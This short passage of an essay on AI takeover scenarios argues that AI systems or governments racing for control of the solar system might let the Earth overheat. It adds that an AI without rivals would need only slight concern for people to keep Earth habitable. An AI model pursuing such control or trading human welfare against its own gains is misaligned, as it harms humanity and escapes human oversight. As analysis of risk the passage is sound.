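Rivalry could make even a lead of a few months valuable. If two AI systems or two governments were racing for control of the solar system, the one that let the Earth overheat might win, and each would have reason to fear that the other would let it happen. An AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, so it would need to care only a little about people to keep the Earth habitable.
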